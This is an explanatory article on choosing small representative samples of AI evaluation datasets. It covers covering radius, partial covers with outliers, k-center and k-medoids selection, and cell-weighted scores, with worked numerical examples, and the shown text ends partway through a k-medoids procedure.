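# Representative evaluation samples: closeness to a dataset in input distance, how to check it, and what it says about the score

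## Small evaluation sets and the datasets they stand for

A representative evaluation sample is a small part of an evaluation dataset, used to estimate how an AI model would do on the whole dataset. The dataset has N items, each pairing an input (such as an exam question, a bug report, or a photograph) with a rule for grading the model's response. The model's score on an item is the grade its response gets, usually a number between 0 and 1 and often just 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The full score is the average over all N items, and the sample score is the average over the n items in the sample, which are the ones the evaluator runs.

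People evaluate models on a sample of a dataset because running all of it costs too much. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks (public datasets for comparing models) for AI agents, which work through multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, with one attempt per task. Hugging Face estimates in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) that eight attempts per task would cost roughly $320,000. Plain question-and-answer benchmarks cost less per item, but developers run them repeatedly during training. The Pythia project released 2,464 checkpoints, which are copies of its models saved at different stages of training, and Hugging Face cites a warning that testing checkpoints on that scale can cost more than the training did.

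Limited computing time is another reason to use small samples. For *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), a study of small models on local hardware, the initial estimate was 200 days of computing. The researchers randomly drew 200 of the 1,319 items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 20 items from each of the 14 categories in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, or 280 of its 12,032 items. With these samples, the estimate fell to about 7 days.

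### What a sample can stand in for

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shrinking benchmarks, puts the aim in one line. Write θ_full for the result of the full evaluation and θ_comp for the estimate that comes out of the cheaper one. The evaluator wants

L(θ_comp, θ_full) ≤ ε, at a lower cost than the full evaluation,

where ε is the error the evaluator can tolerate and L measures the difference between the two results. A lot hangs on L, because the result may be a score or a ranking of several models, and a sample can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose two models have full scores of 0.80 and 0.60, and a sample of slightly harder items gives them 0.70 and 0.50. The ranking is perfect, and both scores are off by ten points.

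Ranking models generally takes a smaller sample than estimating their scores. In *GISTBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models infer people's interests, random samples of 10 of the 982 users ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full set, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 means identical order). The correlation may differ for other models, since models with similar scores are harder to rank than models with widely spaced scores.

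How closely a sample's score matches the full dataset's score may depend more on the sample's size than on which items it contains. *MINCE* (2026) takes stored results from seven models, simulates many random subsets at each of several sizes, and records the worst gap between subset score and full score. It then fixes one random subset at the size beyond which adding items barely shrinks that gap. If its premise is right that the choice of items matters less when there are enough of them, careful selection helps mainly when the budget is too small for that many items.

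A sample can also be chosen to represent the dataset's range of inputs, which does not require running a model. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) select prompts using only the text and other information that comes with each item, so that every item in the collection has something similar in the sample. They do this because a newly released benchmark has no past results to select from. They still judge their samples by how well these reproduce the models' full scores, and whether similarity of inputs achieves that is a separate question.

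Published small sets tend to mix these aims. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, has a Lite version with 300 of its 2,294 tasks. Its maintainers say they chose the tasks to preserve the distribution and difficulty of the original, while focusing on self-contained bug fixes. These goals conflict, because a set that favours self-contained fixes no longer has the original mix. Lite also leaves out one of the 12 code repositories. EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini* describes another reduced set, with 50 of 500 tasks, as keeping the same distribution of performance, test pass rates and difficulty. This similarity is based partly on how earlier models performed, so it may not hold for the next model.

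### Two senses of "representative"

Evaluators call sets like these representative, which can mean that a sample contains every kind of thing in the whole (the covering sense) or that it has the same proportions as the whole (the proportional sense). In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) call the covering sense "Noah's Ark" and the proportional sense "the model train set". They reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, and found the covering sense in 66 and the proportional sense in 15 (a paper could use both).

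*Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the senses of "representative" conflict. A model has to detect hate speech in Portuguese wherever people speak the language. Most Portuguese text online is Brazilian, so a random sample of it is mostly Brazilian, and the model's score on that sample is weak evidence of how well it works in Angola or Mozambique.

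Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 posts: 900 from Brazil, 60 from Portugal, 30 from Angola and 10 from Mozambique. A model is right on 90% of the Brazilian posts and half of the others, so its full score is 0.86. A proportional sample of 20 has 18 posts from Brazil, one from Portugal, one from Angola and none from Mozambique. The model should score about 0.86 on it. On a covering sample with five posts from each country, the model should score about 0.60. This is a poor estimate of the full score, but the covering sample is much better for discovering that the model is less accurate outside Brazil. An evaluator who knows the country shares can weight each country's result by its share, which should bring the estimate back to about 0.86, though it will be noisy with only five posts per country.

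The 280 MMLU-Pro items have the same issue to a lesser degree. They include 20 items from each category, so their plain average counts all categories equally, regardless of their sizes in the full benchmark.

### A short history of the word

Statisticians argued over these senses long before anyone evaluated a model. In 1895, Anders Kiaer, the first director of Norway's statistical office, defended what he called the representative method at the International Statistical Institute. The method was to study a carefully chosen part that reflects the whole in miniature. According to Brewer's *The First Controversy*, most of his colleagues believed that only a complete count could give useful information. One critic objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts" (quoted in Chasalow and Levy, 2021, *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*).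 Kiaer compared the population to a large barrel and the sample to a small one. He argued that if samples from every direction show the same contents in both, one may study the small barrel further and draw conclusions about the large one. He had no theory of how wrong those conclusions could be.

Lucien March suggested random selection in 1903. The British statistician Arthur Bowley developed the idea, writing in 1910 that every member of the group should have nearly the same chance of inclusion. By the mid-1920s the International Statistical Institute had accepted sampling and let investigators choose between random selection and purposive selection, which means deliberately picking units so that the sample matches the whole on known characteristics.

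The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani then used purposive selection on Italy's 1921 census. The original sheets were due to be destroyed, and Gini and Galvani wanted to keep a part that would serve future research, including on questions nobody had yet thought of. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics matched the national ones. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) reports that those seven averages agreed well, but the averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly. The full distributions agreed worse still, even for the seven matched characteristics.

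The size of the units was part of the problem. Some of the districts had about a million inhabitants, and a sample of only 29 units that large depends heavily on chance. An evaluation sample of a few hundred single items avoids this problem, but a match on known characteristics still guarantees nothing about an unknown characteristic unless the two are connected. The score of a model that nobody has run yet is one such unknown characteristic.

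Gini and Galvani came to doubt that the words "a generally representative sample" could have any precise sense. Neyman thought they could, but he defined a representative method of sampling instead of a representative sample. A method is representative under his definition if a statistician can assign an interval to every possible sample so that the intervals miss the true value no more often than a stated rate, whatever the unknown properties of the population. Random sampling meets this definition, but purposive selection does not because its accuracy depends on hypotheses that only an extensive enquiry could test. A representative method can still produce an unrepresentative sample. Chasalow and Levy quote a statistician who observed in 1939 that long-run guarantees are little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw". People still call individual samples representative. Choosing a sample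 for its closeness to a dataset is a form of purposive selection.

### What chance alone guarantees

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, is a guarantee of the kind Neyman wanted, and it is the yardstick for any cleverer way of choosing a sample. Take n random draws, each with a value between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, their average differs from the true average by no more than a fixed margin:

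|sample score − full score| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here δ is the largest probability the evaluator will accept that the sample score misses the full score by more than the margin. For n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.689/400) = 0.096. So a model's score on the 200 random GSM8K items is within about ten percentage points of its full score, with at most a 5% chance of a larger miss. With 50 random items, the margin would be 0.19. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

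The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset or on the inputs, so the guarantee holds whether the items are near-copies of one another or very different. It also needs no assumption about how the model behaves, but it does require a random draw. If somebody picks 50 items by hand, however carefully, the inequality gives no margin, and any guarantee needs a different argument.

### Distance, neighbours and embeddings

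The usual way to judge whether a small evaluation set represents a dataset is to compare how similar their inputs are. An input distance measures how different two inputs are. It is zero for identical inputs, larger for less similar ones, and can be computed without running the model under test. For points on a line, it is the gap between them. An item's nearest neighbour is the sample item at the smallest distance from it.

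To measure the distance between exam questions, evaluators usually convert each question into an embedding. This is a list of numbers, often thousands long, that a separate model assigns to a text. Texts with related content tend to get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between them. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Yao and colleagues embed each prompt together with its reference answer or other grading information, then represent it by the sample item with the highest cosine similarity to it.

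In a small example, a dataset has ten items whose inputs lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 13, 20, 21 and 60. The model is right at 0, 1, 2, 20 and 21 and wrong on the other five, so its score on the full dataset is 0.5. The evaluator doesn't know this and runs the model only on the sample {1, 11, 20}.

| Input | Model's score | Nearest sample item | Distance to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
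| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 21 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The model is right on two of the three sample items, so the unweighted sample score is 0.67. This is as close to the dataset's score of 0.5 as an unweighted score on three items can be, because three right-or-wrong items can only average 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The result doesn't show that the sample was well chosen, since 100 of the 120 possible three-item samples come equally close.

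The evidence for this sample is in the last two columns of the table. Nine of the ten items lie within 2 of a sample item, and the model's score on each equals its score on that nearest neighbour. The item at 60 lies 40 away from its nearest neighbour in the sample, the item at 20, and the model fails at 60 but succeeds at 20. Whether the sample counts as close to the dataset depends on how the evaluator treats the item at 60. The covering radius, which is the largest distance in the table, is 40, but it drops to 2 if the evaluator may set aside one item in ten as an outlier.

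An evaluator who justifies reporting the 0.67 by the sample's closeness to the dataset therefore needs to know how to define closeness, how to check a sample for it, and what, if anything, it proves about the full score.

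## Covering a dataset within a given distance, with some outliers allowed

The covering radius is the simplest measure of how close a sample is to its dataset. If d(x, S) is the distance from a dataset item x to the nearest item in the sample S, the covering radius is

R(S) = max d(x, S), over all dataset items x

If R(S) is 5, balls of radius 5 around the sample items cover the whole dataset, and smaller balls would miss at least one item. R(S) depends only on the dataset item farthest from its nearest sample item. In the ten-point example, the radius of {1, 11, 20} would still be 40 if every item except the one at 60 were at the same position as a sample item.

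These distances are measured from each dataset item to the nearest sample item. Measuring from each sample item to the nearest dataset item is useful only if the sample contains items from outside the dataset, such as newly written questions. If the sample is a subset of the dataset, those distances are always 0, so even the one-item sample {60} gets a perfect result. For the same reason, a plot of embeddings needs to show that every part of the dataset's cloud has a sample point nearby, not just that every sample point lies inside the cloud.

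### Leaving some items uncovered

A single remote item can determine the covering radius, and the only way to reduce the radius is then to use a sample item to cover it. *Algorithms for facility location problems with outliers* (Charikar, Khuller and colleagues, 2001) addresses this problem in placing facilities close to clients, where a few very distant clients could distort the whole plan. The paper requires only a stated fraction of the clients to be served and lets the algorithm choose which ones.

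The same idea gives the partial cover. A sample S is a partial cover with radius r and outlier share α if

(number of dataset items with d(x, S) ≤ r) / N ≥ 1 − α

Zheng, Liu and colleagues introduced a definition of this kind for choosing small training sets in *Coverage-Centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022). They call it a p-partial r-cover, where p is the covered share (1 − α here). Their version covers a probability distribution instead of a finite dataset, so p is the probability that a new draw falls within r of the sample. They estimate p from a separate test set because the distribution can't be observed directly. An evaluator who has the whole dataset can calculate the covered share exactly by counting the points within r of the sample.

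To find r, the evaluator computes d(x, S) for all N items and discards the z largest distances, where z is the number of outliers that α permits. The largest remaining distance, which is the (z + 1)th largest overall, is r. Bhardwaj, Dabas and Gupta (2026) call it the robust radius in *OverclusterDRG*. For the 280-item sample of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, this means computing about 3.4 million distances, which an ordinary computer can do quickly once it has the embeddings.

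In small datasets, rounding affects how many outliers are allowed. Friedler and Mount, in *Approximation algorithm for the kinetic robust K-center problem*, require the balls to cover at least a share t of the points, rounded up to a whole number. With ten items and t = 0.95, the balls must cover all ten, so a 5% outlier share allows no outliers.

### Radius and share belong together

A sample's radius depends on the share of the dataset it must cover. The table compares {1, 11, 20} with {1, 13, 60}, which uses one of its items to cover the remote point. Lowering the share by 10 percentage points allows one more outlier.

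| Sample | 100% covered | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 11, 20} | 40 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 13, 60} | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Which sample is closer to the dataset depends on whether an item may be left out. If every item has to be covered, {1, 13, 60} is five times as close as {1, 11, 20}. If one item may be left out, {1, 11, 20} is more than three times as close.

Zheng and colleagues plotted this curve of radius against share for two subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Each subset contained a tenth of the training images. One was random, and the other favoured images that a model had repeatedly learned and then forgotten during training, which are generally the hard ones. The curves crossed at a covered share of about 80%, so here too which subset was closer depended on the share. The area under each curve is the mean distance, which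 summarises the curve in a single number.

r and α are informative only together, because any sample is a partial cover for some pair of values. At r = 0, a sample covers only its own items and exact copies of them, so α is 1 − n/N if there are no copies. At α = 0, r is the full covering radius. The claim "the sample is within 0.3 of the dataset" is therefore empty without the share covered, as is "the sample covers 95% of the dataset" without the radius. An evaluator who picks both numbers after seeing the curve can choose the most flattering point on it. Fixing α in advance and reporting r avoids this, as does printing the whole curve.

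The steepness of the curve near full coverage shows how much the radius depends on a few items. Ding (2023), in *Sublinear Time Algorithms for Several Geometric Optimization (With Outliers) Problems*, studies the smallest single ball that encloses a set of points, and calls a set stable if removing a small share of the points cannot shrink the ball much. For example, a set might be stable in the sense that removing 1% of the points never cuts the radius by 10%. In Ding's view, if a set is unstable, either the few points responsible should count as outliers or the data needs several balls. Samples can be examined in a similar way. Setting aside one item cuts the radius of {1, 11, 20} by 95%, so the radius of 40 measures how far that item is from the sample and gives little information about the other nine. For {1, 13, 60}, setting aside one item cuts the radius by only an eighth.

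### Farthest-first selection

Finding the n-item sample with the smallest covering radius is the k-center problem, where k is the number of centres (here n). The problem is easy for points on a line, but Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, prove that it is NP-hard even for points in a plane with distances measured along the two axes. Nobody therefore expects a method that is both exact and fast on every dataset.

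The usual shortcut is farthest-first selection, which Teofilo Gonzalez published in 1985:

1. Start with any dataset item.
2. Find the dataset item farthest from everything in the sample so far, and add it.
3. Repeat until the sample has n items.

Suppose the evaluator starts at 0 in the ten-point example and wants three items. The second pick is 60, the item farthest from 0. The third is 21, because it is 21 away from its nearest pick, 0, and every other item is closer to its own nearest pick. The sample {0, 21, 60} has radius 10, because the items at 10 and 11 are both 10 away from their nearest picks. The best possible radius for three items is 8, which {1, 13, 60} achieves.

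Farthest-first selection gives a radius at most twice the smallest possible. To see why, let R* be the smallest radius that any n items can achieve, and suppose that after n picks some item x is more than 2R* from all of them. Each pick after the first was the item farthest from the earlier picks, so it was at least as far from them as x was, and therefore more than 2R* away. The n picks and x are then n + 1 items that all lie more than 2R* apart. But the best sample covers the dataset with n balls of radius R*, so at least two of these items share a ball and are at most 2R* apart, which is a contradiction.

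The guarantee also gives a lower bound on the radius of any sample of the same size. If farthest-first selection of three items ends with radius 10, no three-item sample can have a radius below 5, so an evaluator who needed a radius of 4 would need more than three items. Ding, Yu and Wang (2019) note in *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* that a fast method that always guaranteed a factor below 2 would imply P = NP.

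The last step of the proof uses the triangle inequality, by which the direct distance between two items is never longer than a detour through a third. One minus the cosine similarity, a handy measure for embeddings, doesn't obey it. For three texts whose embeddings point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two short steps measure 0.29 each, but the direct distance is 1. The factor of 2 therefore fails for this measure, although it holds for the angle itself.

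*Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) used covering to choose which images people should label for training, and compared greedy selection with an exact search for a smaller radius. The task was to choose 5,000 more images from a set of 50,000, of which 10,000 were already labelled. Greedy farthest-first selection took 2 seconds once the distances were computed. The exact search took about 244 seconds, and classifiers trained on its choices were slightly more accurate. Four minutes of search adds little when the model is expensive to run, so an evaluator with a dataset of this size could use the exact search. However, a gain in training does not establish that a smaller radius makes a sample score more accurate.

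Some evaluators prefer to fix the radius and let it determine the sample size. *Representative Selection in Non Metric Datasets* (Liebman, Chor and Stone, 2015) takes this approach. In its example, each of 100 points in a plane must be within 1 of a representative. Thirteen representatives were enough, but a standard clustering method, which minimises average distance, needed 77 clusters to meet the requirement consistently. Farthest-first selection adapts easily to a fixed radius. It adds items until every item is within that distance of a selected one. With a radius of 2 in the ten-point example, it stops after four items if it picks 11 in the tie between 10 and 11, and after five if it picks 10.

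### Selection when outliers are allowed

If one outlier is allowed in the ten-point example, the best three-item radius falls from 8 to 2. Farthest-first selection misses almost all of this improvement because it picks the very items that the evaluator is willing to ignore, such as 60, its second pick. Setting aside the worst-served item afterwards doesn't help, because {0, 21, 60} leaves both 10 and 11 at distance 10. Its radius with one outlier is therefore still 10, five times the best. With tighter groups, the ratio could be arbitrarily large. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the factor-2 guarantee no longer holds when outliers are allowed.

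The method of Charikar and colleagues looks for crowded places instead of remote ones. It works from a guess g at the radius:

1. Around every dataset item, draw a ball of radius g.
2. Add to the sample the item whose ball contains the most uncovered items.
3. Count everything within 3g of that item as covered.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sample has n items. If too many items are still uncovered, start again with a larger g.

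Take g = 1, with one outlier allowed and ties going to the smaller number. The first pick is 1, whose ball holds three items. The second is 11, whose ball also holds three, and the wider ball of radius 3 adds 13. The third is 20, which covers 20 and 21. Only 60 remains, which is within the outlier limit, so the guess succeeds with the sample {1, 11, 20}. The method guarantees that nine items lie within 3 of the sample, and here they lie within 2, which is the smallest distance possible.

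The guaranteed factor is 3 because of the wider ball. If a ball in the best solution overlaps the ball the method has just picked, all its points lie within 3g of the pick, so the method doesn't have to cover them later. Later researchers lowered the factor to 2. According to *Nearly Optimal Dilation for Non-Uniform k-Center* (2026), Chakrabarty, Goyal and Krishnaswamy did this, as did Harris, Pensyl, Srinivasan and Trinh independently. No fast method can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. Both groups' methods use linear programming, a general technique for optimising under constraints, and the programs become very large. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed up to 94 hours to solve the linear programs for a single case with 20,000 points.

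Ding and colleagues modify farthest-first selection by drawing each item at random from the (1 + ε)z farthest instead of always taking the farthest. At most z of these can be true outliers, so each draw has at least an ε/(1 + ε) chance of picking an ordinary item. If every draw does, the radius is at most twice the best possible, with up to (1 + ε)z items uncovered. But with ε = 1, the guaranteed chance per draw is only one half, so for a sample of 100 items, the chance that all 99 draws after the first pick succeed may be as low as about one in 10^30. Another version draws several items per round, which makes success much more likely but produces a sample larger than n. Bhaskara, Vadgama and Xu also show that simple changes to greedy selection can make it robust to outliers while nearly preserving its guarantees.

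Bhardwaj and colleagues' method has no guarantee but aims for good results in practice. It runs farthest-first selection for n + z steps, so that even if z of the picks are outliers, n remain to cover the other items. From this pool it builds a sample of n items, at each step adding the item that most reduces the radius with z outliers set aside. It then swaps items in and out as long as a swap helps. In the ten-point example it ends with {0, 13, 21}, whose radius with one outlier is 3. A radius of 2 would require the item at 11 or 12, and neither enters the pool.

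They tested four methods on US census records, in 36 combinations of dataset size, sample size and outlier share. Each ratio below is a method's radius divided by a lower bound on the best possible radius, so a ratio of 1 would mean the method's radius was the best possible.

| Method | Guaranteed factor | Average ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most crowded ball first | 3 | 1.173 | 3.60 s |
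| Random draw from the farthest, with a limit on attempts | none | 1.235 | 2.22 s |
| Always take the (z + 1)th farthest | none | 1.280 | 0.002 s |
| Pool of n + z, then swaps | none | 1.147 | 0.36 s |

All four are much better than a factor of 2 or 3 would suggest. The quick rule in the third row is less dependable than the table suggests, since its average ratio rose to 1.92 on health survey data and 1.67 on forest data. These records had only six to ten numerical features, and the outlier shares were 10% and 20%. Text embeddings have far more dimensions, and an evaluator would probably want fewer outliers, so the ranking might not carry over.

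### Why covers become so large

Better selection can shrink a radius by a modest factor, but the number of dimensions has a much larger effect. Suppose the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and every point must be within 0.1 of a sample item in every coordinate. Each sample item then covers a cube with sides of 0.2. Five of these fit along each side, so the sample needs 5^d items. That is 25 for d = 2, 3,125 for d = 5, and about 9.8 million for d = 10.

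Allowing outliers barely reduces the number of items needed. If the points spread evenly through the cube, covering 90% of them still takes at least 90% as many items, or about 8.8 million in ten dimensions.

With a realistic sample of 200 items, the small cubes have to fill a volume of 1, so 200 × (2r)^d must be at least 1. In ten dimensions, r must therefore be at least 0.29. In a hundred dimensions it must be at least 0.47, and a single item at the centre of the cube already achieves 0.5, so the other 199 items reduce the radius by at most about 0.03.

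Covering a dataset of N items never takes more than N items, but it can take almost that many. If 10,000 items are scattered at random in the ten-dimensional cube, only about one in a thousand will have a neighbour within 0.1 in every coordinate, so a sample that covers the dataset at that radius must include nearly all of it.

Real inputs probably don't fill the embedding space, which often has thousands of dimensions. If they did, covering them would be hopeless. Exam questions, for example, vary in far fewer independent ways than their embeddings have coordinates. Ding and colleagues measure this with the doubling dimension, the smallest ρ for which any ball can be covered by at most 2^ρ balls of half its radius. Halving the radius of a cover then multiplies the number of balls by at most 2^ρ, which is 4 if ρ is 2 and 1,024 if ρ is 10. They assume a low doubling dimension only for the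 ordinary items and let the outliers lie anywhere, which is a good reason to allow outliers even when doing so hardly changes the number of balls needed to cover a uniform cube.

The number of random draws needed grows in the same way. *An Algorithm for Learning Smaller Representations of Models With Scarce Data* (de Wynter, 2020) restates a theorem by Niyogi and colleagues on how many random points are enough for the balls around them to capture the shape of a smooth surface. The number grows with the dimension of the surface itself, even if the surface sits in a space with many more dimensions. But de Wynter warns that real data tends to be sparse and may not lie on any such surface.

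An evaluator can test this by running farthest-first selection once on the dataset for many picks. Each sample extends the previous one, so a single run gives the radius at every sample size. If the radius halves with every fourfold increase in sample size, a small cover is realistic. If the radius has barely shrunk after several hundred picks, the sample will not be usefully close to the dataset, and a better algorithm is unlikely to change that.

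### Near-duplicates, rare groups and isolated items

The covering radius doesn't depend on how many near-copies of an item the dataset contains, but the outlier share does. Suppose the ten-point dataset gains 90 near-copies of the item at 1. The one-item sample {1} now has 93 of the 100 items within 1 of it, so it is a partial cover with r = 1 and α = 0.07. Before the copies were added, it covered only three of the ten items, and the seven items from 10 to 60 are still uncovered. This may not harm the estimate of the full score, since the copies dominate that score too, but the sample is useless for showing what kinds of item the dataset contains.

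Near-duplicates can also waste places in the sample. Boehmer and Wittmann examine measures of representativeness through axioms, which are conditions that a sensible measure might have to meet. They study how to choose a short list from many possible designs, each with a different trade-off between goals. The covering radius violates one of their axioms, which requires that when an item is replaced with two almost identical ones, the best selection never includes both and otherwise stays essentially the same.

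For example, suppose four items are at the corners of a rectangle 12 wide and 16 high, with a fifth at the centre, 10 away from each corner. Any best sample of two includes the centre. If the centre item is replaced by two near-copies, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right, they become the best sample of two, because each is slightly closer to the corners on its own side. The evaluator then runs practically the same question twice, and the radius barely shrinks. Merging near-duplicates before selection solves this, provided that the evaluator records how many items each merged one stands for.

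A more serious problem is that a partial cover can leave out a rare group entirely. In the earlier example of 1,000 Portuguese posts, 900 are from Brazil, 60 from Portugal, 30 from Angola and 10 from Mozambique, so the African posts make up 4% of the dataset. With α = 0.05, a sample with none of them can still be an excellent partial cover, and a smaller r makes it more tempting to leave out the posts that are hardest to cover. The model scores 0.86 on all 1,000 posts and 0.875 on the 960 from Brazil and Portugal, so the full score doesn't reveal that the model is wrong about half the posts from Angola and Mozambique. To force the sample to cover even one post from Mozambique, the evaluator would have to set α below 0.01.

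A better fix is to set an outlier share for each group. With 5% per country, rounded down, the sample could leave out 45 posts from Brazil, three from Portugal, one from Angola and none from Mozambique. *A Constant Approximation for Colorful k-Center* (2019) studies this version of the problem, in which each item has a colour and each colour has its own coverage requirement. It is harder than the version with a single requirement. The most crowded ball is no longer an obvious choice, because it may contain many items of one colour and none of another. The evaluator also has to know the groups beforehand, so this method doesn't protect a rare kind of item that nobody has labelled.

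Measures of representativeness disagree about whether a sample must include isolated items. Boehmer and Wittmann define an outlier as an item that is farther from every other item than any two of the others are from each other. The item at 60 is an outlier because its nearest neighbour is 39 away and no two of the other nine are more than 21 apart. Their axiom of outlier consistency requires every best selection of two or more items to include such an item. The covering radius satisfies the axiom. In this example, a sample without 60 has a radius of at least 39, while a sample with 60 and any other item has a radius of at most 21. A rival measure, which chooses items as far from one another as possible, violates the axiom.

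A partial cover that allows even one outlier breaks the axiom by design. The axiom is reasonable for a short list of designs, because an isolated design is a distinct option that the person choosing would want to see. It is harder to justify for an evaluation sample. The item at 60 counts for a tenth of the full score, but including it uses a third of the sample and raises the best radius for the other nine items from 2 to 8. In a dataset of 10,000 items, one isolated item counts for only a ten-thousandth of the score. An evaluator who wants to estimate the full score should normally leave that item uncovered, but one who is looking for unusual failures should run the model on it whatever the radius.

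### Outliers are not errors

In a partial cover, an outlier is an item farther than the given distance from everything in the sample, and it may have nothing wrong with it. In statistics, the word often means a suspect value. Friedler and Mount describe outliers as a minority of points whose deviant behaviour can obscure the trends of the majority, and robust methods aim to keep such points from corrupting the result.

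An outlier need not be an unusual item. At r = 1, the sample {1, 11, 20} leaves out 13, which belongs to the tight group from 10 to 13. If 12 replaces 11 in the sample, 13 is covered and 10 becomes the outlier. Whether such an item is an outlier depends on the sample and the radius as much as on the item. A question with a wrong answer key can also sit in the middle of a dense group, where any decent sample covers it, so checking coverage will never reveal the error.

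Confusing the two senses can make an evaluation misleading. Sener and Savarese allow at most one outlier per 10,000 unlabelled images, which is enough to remove little more than a few oddities. When Zheng and colleagues plot radius against share, they leave out every test image that a model trained on the full dataset gets wrong, because some of these images lie much farther from the chosen subsets than the rest. The model is about 95% accurate, so this excludes nearly 5% of the images. That may be tolerable for comparing training sets, but in an evaluation it would remove some of the items the evaluator most needs to know about, and a reported coverage of 100% would mean about 95%. Items outside the radius still belong to the dataset, and the model's results on them still count towards the full score.

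## Average distance and matching proportions

A sample can have an item close to every item in a dataset and still give a badly wrong score. The covering radius depends on how far items are from the sample, but not on how many items share the same nearest sample item. Suppose that 990 of a dataset's 1,000 items are A and its near-copies, the other 10 are B and its near-copies, and the sample is {A, B}. Every item is then very close to a sample item. If the model is right on A and its copies and wrong on B and its copies, the score on the full dataset is 0.99. The unweighted sample score is 0.5, because A and B count equally even though A represents 990 items and B represents 10. A stricter limit on the covering radius or outlier share would not reveal the problem, since both are already close to zero.

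### Cells and cell weights

The repair is to count each sample item in proportion to the number of dataset items it stands for. Those items form its cell: all the dataset items, itself included, that have it as their nearest sample item. (An item exactly halfway between two sample items can go to either.) The cell-weighted score is

Σ (cell size of s / N) × (model's score on s), over all sample items s

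For {A, B} this gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, which is the full score.

In the ten-point example, the cells of {1, 11, 20} are {0, 1, 2}, {10, 11, 12, 13} and {20, 21, 60}, with sizes 3, 4 and 3. The model is right at 1 and 20 and wrong at 11, so the cell-weighted score is 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6. This is closer to the full score of 0.5 than the unweighted score of 0.67 because the weights correct the proportions. They don't bring the sample any closer to the other items, and all of the remaining error comes from the item at 60. The model fails on that item, but it counts as a success because the model succeeds on the nearest sample item, 20, which is 40 away.

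In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) score models this way, using between one and 30 items from a classification benchmark. They weight the model's confidence in the right answer to each item by the size of that item's cell. They measure distance using earlier models' results instead of the inputs, so two items are close if the models that were confident on one tended to be confident on the other. The weights are calculated the same way for any distance, and they also try them with text embeddings.

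Cell weights require no extra model runs, because the cells depend only on distances. Yao and colleagues nevertheless estimate the score on a benchmark with an unweighted average over the items selected from it, so each item counts equally however many prompts it represents.

Very unequal weights can also make a score depend almost entirely on one item. If the model happens to get A wrong, the cell-weighted score of {A, B} drops from 0.99 to 0. An evaluator can guard against this by running several items from any very large cell and dividing the cell's weight among them.

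### Mean distance

The mean distance measures how far items are from the sample on average:

M(S) = (1/N) × Σ d(x, S), over all dataset items x

The average distance equals the area under the curve of radius against covered share. When the N distances are sorted from smallest to largest, covering i items requires a radius equal to the i-th distance, so the curve is flat at that height between the shares (i − 1)/N and i/N. The area therefore consists of N bars, each 1/N wide and as tall as one of the distances, which add up to the average. Zheng and colleagues prove the same for a continuous distribution by dividing the area into ever thinner bars.

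For {1, 11, 20}, three bars have height 0, five have height 1, one has height 2 and one has height 40, so the area is 47/10 = 4.7. For {1, 13, 60} it is 2.3. The last bar contributes 4.0 of the 4.7, so a single remote item can still dominate the mean distance of a small dataset, though its influence shrinks as N grows. If the evaluator measures the area only up to a covered share of 90%, the order reverses, with 0.7 for {1, 11, 20} and 1.5 for {1, 13, 60}.

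Mean distance makes it easy to compare samples whose curves cross, such as Zheng and colleagues' random and hard-image subsets of CIFAR-10. The random subset is closer on average, at 0.589 against 0.631. Mean distance changes slowly with sample size, though. A random subset that keeps 70% of the images has a mean distance of 0.496, so the first random subset, which is one-seventh that size, is only about 19% farther away.

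Mean distance also does not fully explain which subset works better. Zheng and colleagues' own method spreads its choices over easy and hard images. When it selected a tenth of the images, the subset's mean distance was 0.592, marginally worse than that of random selection, yet the model trained on it was 85.7% accurate, against 79.0% for the random subset. This result concerns training, where a model may learn disproportionately from hard images, and it need not hold for estimating a score.

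### Choosing a sample with k-medoids

The medoid of a group is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Choosing n dataset items to minimise the mean distance is the k-medoids problem, and the sample items are the medoids of their cells. *A Sub-Quadratic Exact Medoid Algorithm* (2016) sets out a simple procedure:

1. Start with n dataset items.
2. Assign every dataset item to the nearest of them.
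3. Replace each of the n items with the medoid of its cell.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

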